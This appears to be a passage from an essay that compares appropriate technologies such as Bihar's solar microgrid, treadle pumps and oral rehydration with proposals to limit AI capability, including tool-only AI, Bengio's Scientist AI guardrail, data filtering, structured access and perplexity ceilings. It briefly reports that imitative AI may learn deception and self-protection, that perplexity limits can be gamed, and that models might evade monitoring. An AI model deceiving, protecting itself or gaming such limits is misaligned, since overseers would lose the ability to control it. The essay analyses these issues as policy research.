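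When the politician Nitish Kumar came to inaugurate the system, villagers lined up and chanted for "real electricity, not fake electricity", by which they meant the coal-fired grid. Trucks brought a transformer a week later. Grid power was free for households below the poverty line and cost the others three rupees a unit, a third of the solar price or less. Within a year, solar subscribers fell from 380 to 120, and many of those who stayed used it only during power cuts.

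The batteries wore out after about three years and nobody replaced them. In 2020, NewsClick's *Bihar Elections* reported that four buffaloes were sheltering in and around the power station. The Federal's *Not a ray of solar power in Dharnai, Bihar's first solar village* (2025) reported that by the 2025 state election the building had been stripped of its equipment except for panels on the roof.

People disagree about why the solar plant closed. Several villagers blamed the price and the ban on large appliances. Others blamed officials for neglecting the plant. Ramapati Kumar, whose organisation ran it, denied that it had failed. In Scroll.in's *In Bihar's first solar village*, he described it as a demonstration that later suffered from poor upkeep, and said new batteries could revive it. The article dates the grid's arrival to two years after the plant's launch, but the Scientific American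 reporter had already found the grid working by mid-2015.

The order of events supports the villagers who blamed price and capability. They protested within weeks of the launch, when the equipment was new, and most subscribers left while it still worked. Poor maintenance better explains why the plant closed completely instead of surviving as a backup. The two causes may well be connected, because the plant's income would not have bought many batteries. If 120 households each paid 70 rupees a month, the plant would have earned about 100,000 rupees a year, compared with the 27 million it cost to build.

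Maintenance may have mattered more elsewhere. In the state of Odisha, a cyclone damaged another "first solar village". *In Odisha's first solar village, maintenance issues plague the mini solar plant* (Mongabay-India, 2022) quotes residents as saying that nobody had repaired the system or trained them to look after it. All 60 households now use the grid. In a report carried by the Sun Journal, Abhishek Jain, of an Indian energy think tank, also blamed poor management for India's abandoned village systems.

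Better management would not have removed the competition, though. Brookings (2018) noted that almost no Indian microgrid claimed to be cheaper than the grid. Operators sold reliability instead, but this needed expensive batteries and became less of an advantage as the grid improved.

Farmers in Dharnai did keep using some of the limited equipment, including a few of the solar irrigation pumps Greenpeace had given them. The pumps ran in the daytime, needed no batteries and cost nothing to operate. The microgrid also helped the village get the grid, though Greenpeace had not intended this. Villagers told Scientific American that they were grateful to the group for bringing the politician who had delivered it.

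### From better wood stoves to gas

Clean cooking followed a similar path, as the advice of Kirk Smith shows. Smith, a professor of environmental health at the University of California, Berkeley, studied kitchen smoke for decades. He was never wholly committed to wood stoves, and as early as 2002 he argued that poor households should have liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), a bottled fuel.

By 2011 Smith expected the price of gas to rise faster than rural incomes, so he supported advanced wood stoves with small electric fans. He had little hope for older wood stoves, because he estimated that even the best ones with chimneys only halved people's exposure to smoke, while a significant health benefit required a cut of 80 per cent or more (Smith 2011, in *Clean Cookstove Programs*). Factories would have to make the new stoves because village workshops could not handle the ceramics and metal alloys,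 and this ruled out much of what the appropriate technology movement had stood for.

The same document includes an editorial that Smith and Karabi Dutta wrote after talking to village women in India. The women told them to stop comparing new stoves with traditional ones and compare them with gas stoves, which everyone wanted. The fan stove did fairly well by that standard. Its fuel was free, it could not explode, and it boiled large pots quickly, but the cook had to chop the wood and keep feeding it in. Smith and Dutta doubted the usual explanation that earlier stoves had failed because they did not suit local cooking. They pointed out that half the world cooked every kind of food on gas or electricity, and that women everywhere would switch to gas once they could afford it. They thought culture might matter more when a new stove was only slightly better than the old one. That would fit the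 Orissa trial, where most families kept cooking on their traditional stoves.

Three years later, Smith put more emphasis on gas and electricity. Smith and Sagar (2014), in *Making the clean available*, argued that India had spent decades trying to make wood and dung burn more cleanly, and should now also try to make gas and electricity more widely available. A third of Indians already cooked with gas or electricity, but about 700 million still used open wood or dung stoves, a number that had not changed in decades despite hundreds of programmes.

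The World Health Organization reached much the same view in its guidelines that November. WHO (2014) said that most of the stoves and other solid-fuel measures promoted in recent years had "not even come close" to safe smoke levels in everyday use, and called for faster access to clean fuels. It accepted that poorer rural homes would need intermediate steps for some time.

Since 2016, India's government has given subsidised cooking gas connections to 103 million women from poor families. Yet most rural households still use solid fuel, according to the Isaac Centre for Public Policy's *Reforming LPG Subsidy Program for India's Energy Transition* (2024). A connection provides a stove and a first cylinder, but families then have to pay for refills, while wood and dung are often free. *Supply Considerations for Scaling Up Clean Cooking Fuels for Household Energy* (Puzzolo, Zerriffi and colleagues,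 2019) adds that many rural users have to travel to a shop to exchange an empty cylinder. Gas was more capable than solid fuel but, unlike grid power in Bihar, it was not also cheaper than the alternative.

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers in India, Guatemala, Peru and Rwanda gave half of 3,200 pregnant women a gas stove and free fuel deliveries, which removed both the cost of gas and the trip to fetch it. The other half went on cooking mainly with wood or dung. The women given gas switched to it almost completely. *Liquefied petroleum gas or biomass cooking and severe infant pneumonia* (McCollum, McCracken and colleagues, 2024) reports that sensors detected their old stoves in use on a median of 0.4 per cent of days. Their infants' exposure to fine smoke particles was 63 per cent lower than in the other group.

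The health results were disappointing, with no clear improvement in any of the trial's four main outcomes. There were 85 cases of severe pneumonia among infants in the gas group and 90 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Birth weights averaged 2,921 grams in the gas group and 2,898 in the other, according to *Exposure–response relationships for personal exposure to fine particulate matter*, which was not a significant difference either. Gas did not reduce stunting. *Liquefied Petroleum Gas or Biomass for Cooking and Effects on Blood Pressure* (Peel, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found no clear effect on systolic pressure among older women in the same households.

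These results do not show that smoke is harmless. The pneumonia estimate is compatible with anything from a 36 per cent reduction to a 44 per cent increase. Most of the infants were vaccinated against the main bacterial causes of pneumonia, and the pneumonias those bacteria cause may be the kinds that smoke makes worse. Eighteen months of cleaner air may also be too little to undo the effects of a lifetime of smoke in a woman of fifty. The air was still dirtier than the World Health Organization recommends, perhaps partly because the neighbours were still burning wood. By Smith's 2011 estimate, a 63 per cent cut in exposure would not have been enough.

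## Which limited technologies spread, and did they stay limited?

The treadle pump, a foot-powered irrigation pump, is the appropriate technology movement's best-known success. Polak thought only a handful of the movement's tools had reached even 10,000 people, but farmers in Bangladesh bought hundreds of thousands of treadle pumps. Many of those farmers later switched to diesel pumps. Wind turbines, oral rehydration salts and mobile money also started out small or simple and now serve many millions of people, but not all of them have stayed small or simple.

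### A pump for $25

The operator stands on two poles and steps up and down. Each pole works a piston in its own metal cylinder. The rising piston sucks water up a pipe from a shallow well, and a valve stops the water from running back. Because one piston rises as the other falls, the water flows almost continuously. In a single-cylinder pump, the operator wastes effort getting the water moving again at every stroke.

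Shah, Alam and colleagues, in *Pedaling out of Poverty*, put the pump's output at 1.0 to 1.2 litres a second when the water was 3 to 3.5 metres down. At a comfortable pace, a person could pump 50 to 55 litres a minute from 3 metres but only 18 from 5 metres. Most people stopped within 40 minutes. One pump could irrigate about 0.7 acres.

The Water and Sanitation Program (2000), an international partnership, reported that the charity behind the bamboo wells of northern Bangladesh developed the pump in 1979. The Los Angeles Times (1995) instead credited the idea to a local farmer named Deb. The charity paid half the price and had about 200 field staff promoting the pump, but was selling only about 7,000 a year by 1984.

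International Development Enterprises (IDE), Polak's organisation, took up the pump in 1985 and sold it through ordinary traders. It recruited small workshops to make the pumps and village hardware shops to sell them, and let the workshops earn 10 to 20 per cent and the shops 15 per cent. It inspected and branded the pumps, trained installers, and toured the countryside showing a 90-minute promotional film to about 3,000 people at a time. A pump and its well cost $20 to $26.

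IDE soon lost control of the market it had created. Any workshop that could roll and weld sheet metal could make the pump, and 20 independent workshops were making it by 1988. They used thinner steel and charged less. Over the next two years, demand for IDE's pumps fell by more than 40 per cent while its competitors' sales more than tripled. IDE recovered only when it began offering cheaper grades too.

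Around 2000, half of all buyers chose the pump made of the thinnest steel, although it cost more per year of use than the thickest. Without the well, the thinnest pump cost 180 to 200 taka (about $4) and lasted one or two years. The thickest cost 230 to 300 taka and lasted five to seven. Taking the middle of each range, the thinnest cost about 127 taka per year of use and the thickest 44. IDE thought many buyers of the thinnest pump knew this and preferred to keep the cash.

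Nobody knows exactly how many pumps farmers bought. IDE claimed 1.3 million in Bangladesh by 2000. Shah and colleagues found more than a million plausible, based on the workshops' output, but thought only 700,000 to 800,000 were still in use. Polak's *Death of Appropriate Technology II* (2010) gives 1.5 million customers, and RWSN's *Treadle pump* gives about two million sales each in Bangladesh and India. The Indian figure looks high, since Ashden's *International Development Enterprises India (IDEI) / Pedalling farmers out of poverty* (2009) reports just over 750,000 from IDE's Indian branch. Even the lowest of these figures is far above the figure for anything else the movement designed.

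Shah and colleagues also surveyed about 2,400 households in Bangladesh, eastern India and Nepal, 300 of which owned treadle pumps. They concluded that a pump raised a family's net income by roughly $100 a year, mostly because the family could grow vegetables or high-yielding winter rice on one carefully tended plot. Rice and potato yields on these plots were often higher than those of farmers with diesel pumps.

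The $100 is a rough estimate based on crops, yields and average prices rather than household accounts. Pump owners generally already had more land than neighbours without pumps, and IDE helped support the study. Even a quarter of that gain would have paid for the pump in a year. In an earlier survey of 151 Bangladeshi owners, 93 per cent had recovered their money in a single season.

The pump took a lot of labour. Abdul Rahim, whom the researchers chose to show the pump at its best, grew aubergines on a third of an acre. He expected to sell $1,600 worth after spending $350 on inputs. Two men took turns pedalling for 10 to 12 hours a day over six or seven months, which added up to around 400 days of work. After inputs, that came to about $3 per day of work, which was a good return for a family with no other work but a poor one for anyone who could find a better-paid job.

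### What happened when diesel engines became cheap

For most of the 1980s, Bangladesh restricted imports of Chinese engines because officials considered them inferior. The Chinese engines were lighter and cheaper than the Japanese and Indian engines already on sale. Small machinery spread quickly after the government lifted the restrictions late in the decade (Biggs and Justice, 2015, *Rural and Agricultural Mechanization*). Two-wheel tractors, which a farmer walks behind, used the same kind of engine as the pumps on shallow tubewells.

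| Year | Shallow tubewells | Two-wheel tractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 67,103 | 500 |
| 1989 | 223,588 | 5,000 |
| 1996 | 325,360 | 100,000 |
| 2006 | 1,182,525 | 300,000 |
| 2010 | 1,425,136 | 400,030 |

Treadle pump production was highest after the import rules changed. Workshops made about 145,000 of the pumps a year in the first half of the 1990s. The number of shallow tubewells grew by about 15,000 a year between 1989 and 1996, then by about 86,000 a year over the following decade.

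Price explains much of the delay. In 2000 a small Chinese diesel pump cost 9,000 to 10,000 taka installed, seven to ten times as much as a treadle pump. Farmers could also buy water from a neighbour with an engine, but this was expensive while few people sold it. One farmer told the Los Angeles Times that he used to pay $37 a season for water, more than his treadle pump had cost.

That changed as engines became more common and wages rose. In *Irrigation when machines overtake men* (The Financial Express, 2018), the economist Abdul Bayes described a survey of about 400 shallow tubewells. Owners rented out three-quarters of them. Among farms of up to an acre, the share owning a tubewell rose from 2 per cent in 2000 to about 18 per cent in 2014.

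Better-off farmers abandoned the treadle pump first. In a Bangladeshi village where people had used it for over ten years, many early buyers had switched to diesel pumps or to purchased water by 1998, while poorer neighbours who had adopted it later still used it. In North Bengal, India, farmers stopped using it as small engines became available and labour grew scarce, even though donors kept paying to promote it.

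IDE moved on as well. *Enhancing irrigation and production capacity of small farmers* (Ahmed, Sarker and colleagues, 2006) describes a two-horsepower diesel tubewell that one of IDE's staff in Bangladesh helped to test with small farmers. By 2016 the organisation, now called iDE, was working on solar pumps.

### Cheap machines made for profit

The Chinese engines had many of the qualities Schumacher wanted, since they were small, cheap and simple enough for rural mechanics. No charity designed them, and Kaplinsky (2009), in *Schumacher Meets Schumpeter*, argued that it was becoming normal for such technology to be developed without charities. Joseph Schumpeter, the other economist in the title, explained innovation by the search for profit. A firm with a new product earns unusually high profits until others copy it, and then has to find another.

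Kaplinsky thought Schumacher had the right idea too early. In the 1970s, poor countries had too few entrepreneurs looking for new products, engineers to develop them, and customers with money to spend. All three had since become more plentiful, especially in China and India. Developing countries' share of the world's research spending rose from about 2 per cent around 1970 to 21 per cent in 2000, though the earlier figure leaves out communist countries and so exaggerates the rise.

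Kaplinsky expected this to change the machines. A firm whose customers earn little has to keep the price down and can leave out features that mainly confer status. If it also operates where wages are low and the electricity often fails, it will tend to develop equipment that uses more labour and survives rough conditions. Kaplinsky cited a South African trader in packaging machinery who used to buy from Germany and Switzerland. The trader could now get three Chinese machines for the price of one European one, and found the Chinese machines sturdier in African conditions. A Ugandan industrialist told Kaplinsky that all of the country's 400 or more new small rice mills came from China.

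Kaplinsky admitted that much of his argument was conjecture, and a few conversations with businessmen can't establish a worldwide trend. *Below the Radar* (Kaplinsky, Chataway and colleagues, 2010) pointed out that more research in poorer countries does not automatically produce goods for poor people. India's drug companies, for instance, supplied the world with cheap generic medicines but aimed their research on new drugs largely at rich patients. Kaplinsky also expected the new machines to come with weaker labour and environmental standards, which Schumacher would have disliked.

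Bangladesh provides better evidence for the argument than his anecdotes. A Japanese aid programme set up a training centre for two-wheel tractors there in the mid-1970s, but the Japanese tractors did not spread. Traders then brought in cheaper Chinese ones, and farmers had about 400,000 by 2010. Mottaleb (2015), in *Uptake of scale appropriate agricultural machinery in Bangladesh*, also considers the loosening of government controls an important reason small farmers took up machinery. However, fuel and equipment were subsidised, so the market was not entirely free.

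These engines have stayed small for a surprisingly long time. Large tractors and combine harvesters have taken some of the market in Vietnam, but single-cylinder diesels still power most farm machinery there. Small plots are probably one reason, since a large tractor is hard to use on half an acre.

### Wind turbines that kept growing

In the 1970s, British alternative-technology groups built small wind turbines for communes and remote cottages, often to designs that a local workshop could make and repair. They hoped to show what a decentralised society might look like. The government was more interested in replacing coal-fired power stations. It gave most of its wind research money to established companies and institutes working on giant turbines, and judged the results by their cost relative to coal power. The small groups got minor work such as measuring wind speeds.

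Small builders had more influence in Denmark. In the mid-1970s the carpenter Christian Riisager connected a home-made 22-kilowatt turbine to the grid. Vestas, then a maker of farm equipment, bought a design from a blacksmith and a young inventor and sold its first turbine in 1979. The state paid 30 per cent of the cost for early buyers, many of whom were groups of neighbours. The table shows how the company's machines grew.

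| Year of first sale or prototype | Rotor diameter (metres) | Maximum output (kilowatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 10 | 30 |
| 2000 | 80 | 2,000 |
| 2014 | 164 | 8,000 |
| 2022 | 236 | 15,000 |

Large turbines have a physical advantage over small ones. The energy a rotor can capture depends on the area it sweeps, which grows with the square of its diameter. A 236-metre rotor sweeps 557 times the area of a 10-metre one, close to the 500-fold increase in output. The energy in the wind rises with the cube of its speed, so a taller tower that reaches wind 10 per cent faster has a third more energy available. One large turbine also needs fewer foundations, cables and repair visits than hundreds of small ones.

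Wind now supplies about 8 per cent of the world's electricity. That is a great success for activists who mainly wanted an alternative to coal and nuclear power. It is much less of a success for those who wanted people to make and control their own energy supply, because no village can build or repair a 15-megawatt turbine, although some people still own shares in large turbines near their homes. The movement never fully agreed on size. In 1978, teachers and volunteers at the Tvind schools in Denmark finished a two-megawatt turbine, then the largest in the world.

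Organic food in Britain followed a similar course. The early growers wanted small mixed farms that sold to people nearby. Supermarkets began selling organic produce but required uniform sizes and year-round supply, and by the early 2000s about 70 per cent of it was imported.

### Oral rehydration salts

Oral rehydration salts have stayed much closer to their original form. Cholera and other diarrhoeal diseases kill mainly by draining the body of water and salt. Hospitals used to replace these through a drip into a vein, which requires sterile fluid, needles and trained staff. Patients can instead drink clean water mixed with glucose and a few salts. During most bouts of diarrhoea the gut can still absorb glucose and sodium together, and water follows them into the body. Salt water without glucose works much less well.

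In 1968, doctors in Dhaka showed that the oral rehydration drink could cut the amount of drip fluid cholera patients needed by about 80 per cent. Three years later, war drove millions of refugees from what became Bangladesh into India, and cholera broke out in the camps. Dilip Mahalanabis, an Indian doctor, was running out of drip fluid, so he had his staff mix the drink in drums and let relatives give it to the patients. About 3.6 per cent of some 3,700 patients died, compared with around 30 per cent before. The drop is too large for chance to explain, although this was not a controlled trial.

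During the 1980s the Bangladeshi charity BRAC sent women to more than 12 million homes to teach mothers to make oral rehydration solution from salt, molasses and water. It paid the teachers according to how much the mothers remembered when a supervisor visited. Factory-made packets costing a few cents later replaced the home-made mixture, and by 2014 about three-quarters of Bangladeshi children with diarrhoea received one.

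Oral rehydration solution cannot replace a drip for patients who are severely dehydrated or cannot drink. It also does not stop the diarrhoea, so parents often want something that seems stronger, such as antibiotics. This may be one reason why fewer than half of children with diarrhoea worldwide receive the solution. The World Health Organization recommended a more dilute formula in 2002 and the addition of zinc tablets in 2004, but the solution is still made from a packet of sugar and salts.

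### Mobile money on basic phones

Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, launched the payment service M-Pesa in March 2007. A customer hands cash to a local agent, usually a shopkeeper, who credits the customer's account. The customer sends money by choosing from a simple menu on the phone. The recipient gets a text message and collects cash from another agent. Neither the sender nor the recipient needs a bank account or a smartphone.

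The British government helped pay for the development of M-Pesa, but users' fees have covered its running costs, and both Safaricom and the agents make money. Kenya had fewer than 1,000 bank branches at the time, so many people had been sending cash home with bus drivers or travelling relatives. M-Pesa had about 9.5 million customers by March 2010 and more than 30 million by 2024.

The phone was a limited device, but it only had to send an instruction. Safaricom's computers, network and agents did everything else, so a farmer in Kenya with the cheapest phone could send money as quickly as anyone else. The solar microgrids in Bihar did limit what farmers could do, since they could not power a refrigerator.

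Even so, M-Pesa did not stay simple. Safaricom added savings and loans in 2012 and a smartphone app in 2021. The limit on a single transfer has risen from an initial 35,000 shillings to 250,000, although inflation accounts for a good part of that increase. The old menu still works on basic phones.

### Why these technologies spread

Ordinary users could afford most of these products and bought them. Sales gave suppliers the feedback that the stove programmes lacked. IDE, for example, learned from lost sales that farmers wanted a cheaper pump. Oral rehydration is the main exception, because governments and charities paid for much of its early spread. BRAC got its feedback for oral rehydration by testing what mothers remembered.

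Users also had no better alternative within reach, which is the main reason off-grid solar did well in parts of Africa. Often an alternative existed but cost too much or was too far away, like a diesel pump in 1990 or a hospital drip in a refugee camp. A lack of competition was not enough to make a product sell, though. Eastern India had no diesel pump smaller than five horsepower, while in Bangladesh the treadle pump competed with small Chinese engines. Yet by 2000, farmers in eastern India and the Nepalese lowlands together had bought only about 200,000 treadle pumps, despite having far more suitable land than Bangladesh.

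Shah and colleagues partly blamed the way IDE's Indian branch sold the pump. The branch offered a single expensive, high-quality model and fixed everyone's margins. In North Bengal, more than 80 per cent of dealers sold fewer than 50 pumps a year, too few for the pump to be worth much attention. In Bangladesh, dozens of competing workshops and about a thousand dealers had a reason to seek out customers.

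Profit alone was not enough in Bangladesh either. When IDE withdrew from its two best districts in 1990, many poor-quality pumps came onto the market and sales fell. IDE responded by setting up its own sales company, but IDE's main donor objected to supporting a profit-making business, and the company became independent in 1995.

Whether a product stayed limited depended mostly on who would gain from making it more capable. A patient who recovers on oral rehydration salts has no use for a drip, so that treatment has stayed simple. Treadle pump owners felt the pump's limits every day and replaced it when they could afford to. People who buy electricity cannot tell how large the turbine is, but turbines grew anyway because manufacturers and wind-farm owners made more money from bigger ones.

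## What kinds of capability limit are AI developers asked to accept?

The treadle pump did little because a $25 pump could not do much more. AI developers, by contrast, can often add a capability at little extra cost, and the people who ask them to hold it back mostly worry about what the system might do, or what someone might do with it. Their proposals would limit a system's ability to act on its own, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, who may use it and when, or how capable it may become overall. Other writers recommend small AI models because they are cheap or can run on users' own machines. These writers are closer to Schumacher, but they are usually choosing a product rather than asking a developer to withhold one.

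### Limits on independent action

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for this kind of limit in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of a research group that warned about advanced AI. He thought the group had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. He gave Google Maps as an example of a tool, since it finds a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. A much more advanced tool would calculate which action best served a goal, then explain that action, its likely effects and the alternatives. An agent would do the same calculation and then take the action itself.

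Karnofsky's tool could be as intelligent as any agent, so its user would give up only the convenience of delegating. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research group, replied that people might be unable to check a plan from a system much smarter than they are. Reading the plan before acting on it would then offer little protection.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, raised an economic objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). People are slow, so a system that waits for them will lose to one that doesn't. If a job has 200 steps that each take a computer one second, an agent finishes in less than four minutes. If someone spends a minute approving each step, the job takes over three hours. Branwen added that agents would also become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose its own experiments and decide how to spend its computing time learns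 more than one that waits for data. Developers who built only tools would therefore fall behind in both speed and intelligence. Frontier developers now sell agents, as he expected.

Some people reply that AI could keep most of its usefulness without a single powerful agent. Eric Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), argued that many separate AI services, each with a bounded task, could do nearly everything people wanted. This seems a good answer for translation or drug design, but a weaker one for work that needs somebody to coordinate the services quickly.

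*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The system would treat people's writing as evidence to explain rather than behaviour to imitate, because an AI that imitates people may learn to deceive and to protect itself.

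Every answer would be a probability that takes several theories into account:

probability of harm = sum over all theories of (probability that the theory is true × probability of harm if it is true)

Suppose an agent tries to run a program on a company's computers. The Scientist AI assigns 90 per cent probability to a theory that puts the risk of serious damage at 0.1 per cent, and 10 per cent to a theory that puts it at 30 per cent. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 30, or about 3.1 per cent. If the company's limit is 1 per cent, the Scientist AI blocks the action, whereas a system that used only the more probable theory would allow it.

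Using the Scientist AI as a guardrail partly answers Branwen's argument, because companies could keep their agents and add a check. The check would still slow the agents somewhat and sometimes block harmless actions. The design also could not prevent its owner from misusing it. The owner could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and having another program carry out each answer.

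The paper was a research plan and did not test a working system. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory, to build such a system, with about $30 million from donors. For comparison, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said that training GPT-4 alone cost more than $100 million.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, gave a more direct answer to the economic objection in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thought the danger came from systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. Developers could still build systems with one or two of these traits, such as a self-driving car, which acts alone but only drives. But he did not expect them to stop there voluntarily. He wanted governments to make companies strictly liable for harm from systems that combined all three. He also wanted them to cap the computation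 used to train any one model at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and to limit how fast it could run.

The training cap may already be too loose. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed training most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Aguirre's cap would have allowed ten times that number.

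### Removing dangerous knowledge

A language model learns mostly from text, so a developer can prevent it from learning about a subject by deleting documents on that subject before training. Most developers have instead trained finished models to refuse dangerous requests. Refusal training offers little protection in an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to comply.

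Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested the deletion of training data in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some of the models, they first removed text that might help someone make a biological weapon. They searched for listed technical terms to find suspicious documents, then used a small language model to assess those documents in context. This filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation needed for training.

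The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore this knowledge by training the models for up to 10,000 steps on up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by existing methods, which developers apply after the main training.

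This is a strong result for open-weight models, but it has limits. A filtered model could still use dangerous information from a user's prompt or a search tool. The retraining text was only about 0.05 per cent the size of the original training text, so an attacker with more text could probably do better. The models were also far smaller than frontier models, which might infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary biology.

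*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, reported a smaller effect. Filtering reduced a model's score on questions about weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so filtering cut the model's margin over guessing by about a third.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), a follow-up by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, suggests that the method works better on larger models. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tested removing individual tokens as well as whole documents. Removing tokens reduced medical knowledge as much as removing documents did, with less harm to other abilities. Their largest filtered model had about as much medical knowledge as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation.

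The choice of medicine also shows what users could lose. A filter for biological weapons removes some knowledge that vaccine researchers need, and a filter for hacking, such as the one the Chinese developer Moonshot used on its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, removes some knowledge that helps people defend their computers. How much users lose depends on how precisely the filter can separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge.

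### Limits on who may use a model, or when

A developer can also build a capable model and restrict access to it. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) describes one version of this, in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers and users send requests over the internet. The developer can then check who the users are, watch for misuse, and cut them off. For example, it might give security researchers a version that helps find flaws in software while refusing that help to everyone else.

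Under a staged release, a developer gives more people access over time. This is meant to let defenders, such as software companies, repair flaws before attackers have the same model. OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator, in four sizes between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

Approved users lose little except some privacy. Others have to wait or go without, and checks may exclude people for reasons unrelated to danger. For example, a freelance security tester in a poor country may find it harder to prove a legitimate need than an employee of a large bank would.

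Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed that developers delay their own use of new models. By Faisal's account, a company that had trained a new frontier model would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. Amodei wants to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems with less and less human oversight. Customers could keep their existing products, though better ones might arrive later.

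### A ceiling on overall capability

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on capability as a whole. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, surpasses them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that these limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

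Altman and Brockman have changed their emphasis since 2023, when they and Sutskever, in *Governance of superintelligence*, called it "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop anyone from creating superintelligence. The two men now write that they would rather never build it than give up human control. Their reason, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, is that even a perfectly aligned AI (one that fully shares its makers' aims) might be impossible to control if it were far beyond human understanding. They also want shared rules, so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

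They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, called the proposal a fancy "way of saying there are no limits" in a comment also titled *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026). That is a little harsh, since a threshold would hold a developer back for as long as its safeguards fell short. But without a specified limit or anyone to check compliance, each company would decide for itself whether its safeguards fell short.

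The proposal does include a yardstick, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward the week before. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems or writing code, and the training rewards success. Pachocki's yardstick, perplexity, measures only the first stage. Researchers give the model *N* tokens of unfamiliar text, note the probability *p* that it gave to each correct token, and calculate:

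loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in four, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. If the probability is one in two, the loss is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

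One advantage of perplexity is that it measures what training achieved rather than how much computation it used. A cap on computation, such as Aguirre's, allows more capable models as researchers learn to train them more efficiently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who preferred perplexity for this reason.

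Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed OpenAI's figures, published Anthropic's own, and described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. One was that it misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

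| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also became more capable at nearly identical losses, scoring 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz notes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released in that time. A limit on loss would have more effect now, because pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

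Kaplan also thought the measure was easy to game. A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost. The AI forecasters Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) gave an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. They imagined a very capable model that never writes the letter Z and gives a probability of zero to any token containing it. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text makes the model's perplexity infinite. An auditor would easily catch this trick but might miss a subtler one.

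The third drawback is that if a limit covered only pretraining, companies would probably put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, adds that Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

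Kaplan would add three other measurements: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already proposed something close to the third in September. Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, because only people inside a company can test a model it has not released.

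The two companies disagree less than this may suggest. Pachocki asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and pointed out that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Kaplan's figures are mainly evidence against a limit based on loss alone. His capability scores come from a competitor of OpenAI, but there is little doubt that o3 ranks above GPT-4.5.

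Larsen and colleagues judged that even the simple version would be worth having. Their larger worry was overhang, meaning progress that companies have made but not yet used. Researchers could keep finding better training methods while the limit held, so a company that later broke the limit, or saw it lifted, could catch up quickly. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes a similar concern to Anthropic. Larsen and colleagues replied that the delay would still provide time and that a first agreement could be improved, but they insisted on a reasonable outside referee.

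Users would lose more under a ceiling than under the other limits, because a ceiling would hold back medicine, teaching and programming along with anything dangerous. They would miss out on future improvements but could keep the models they already had.

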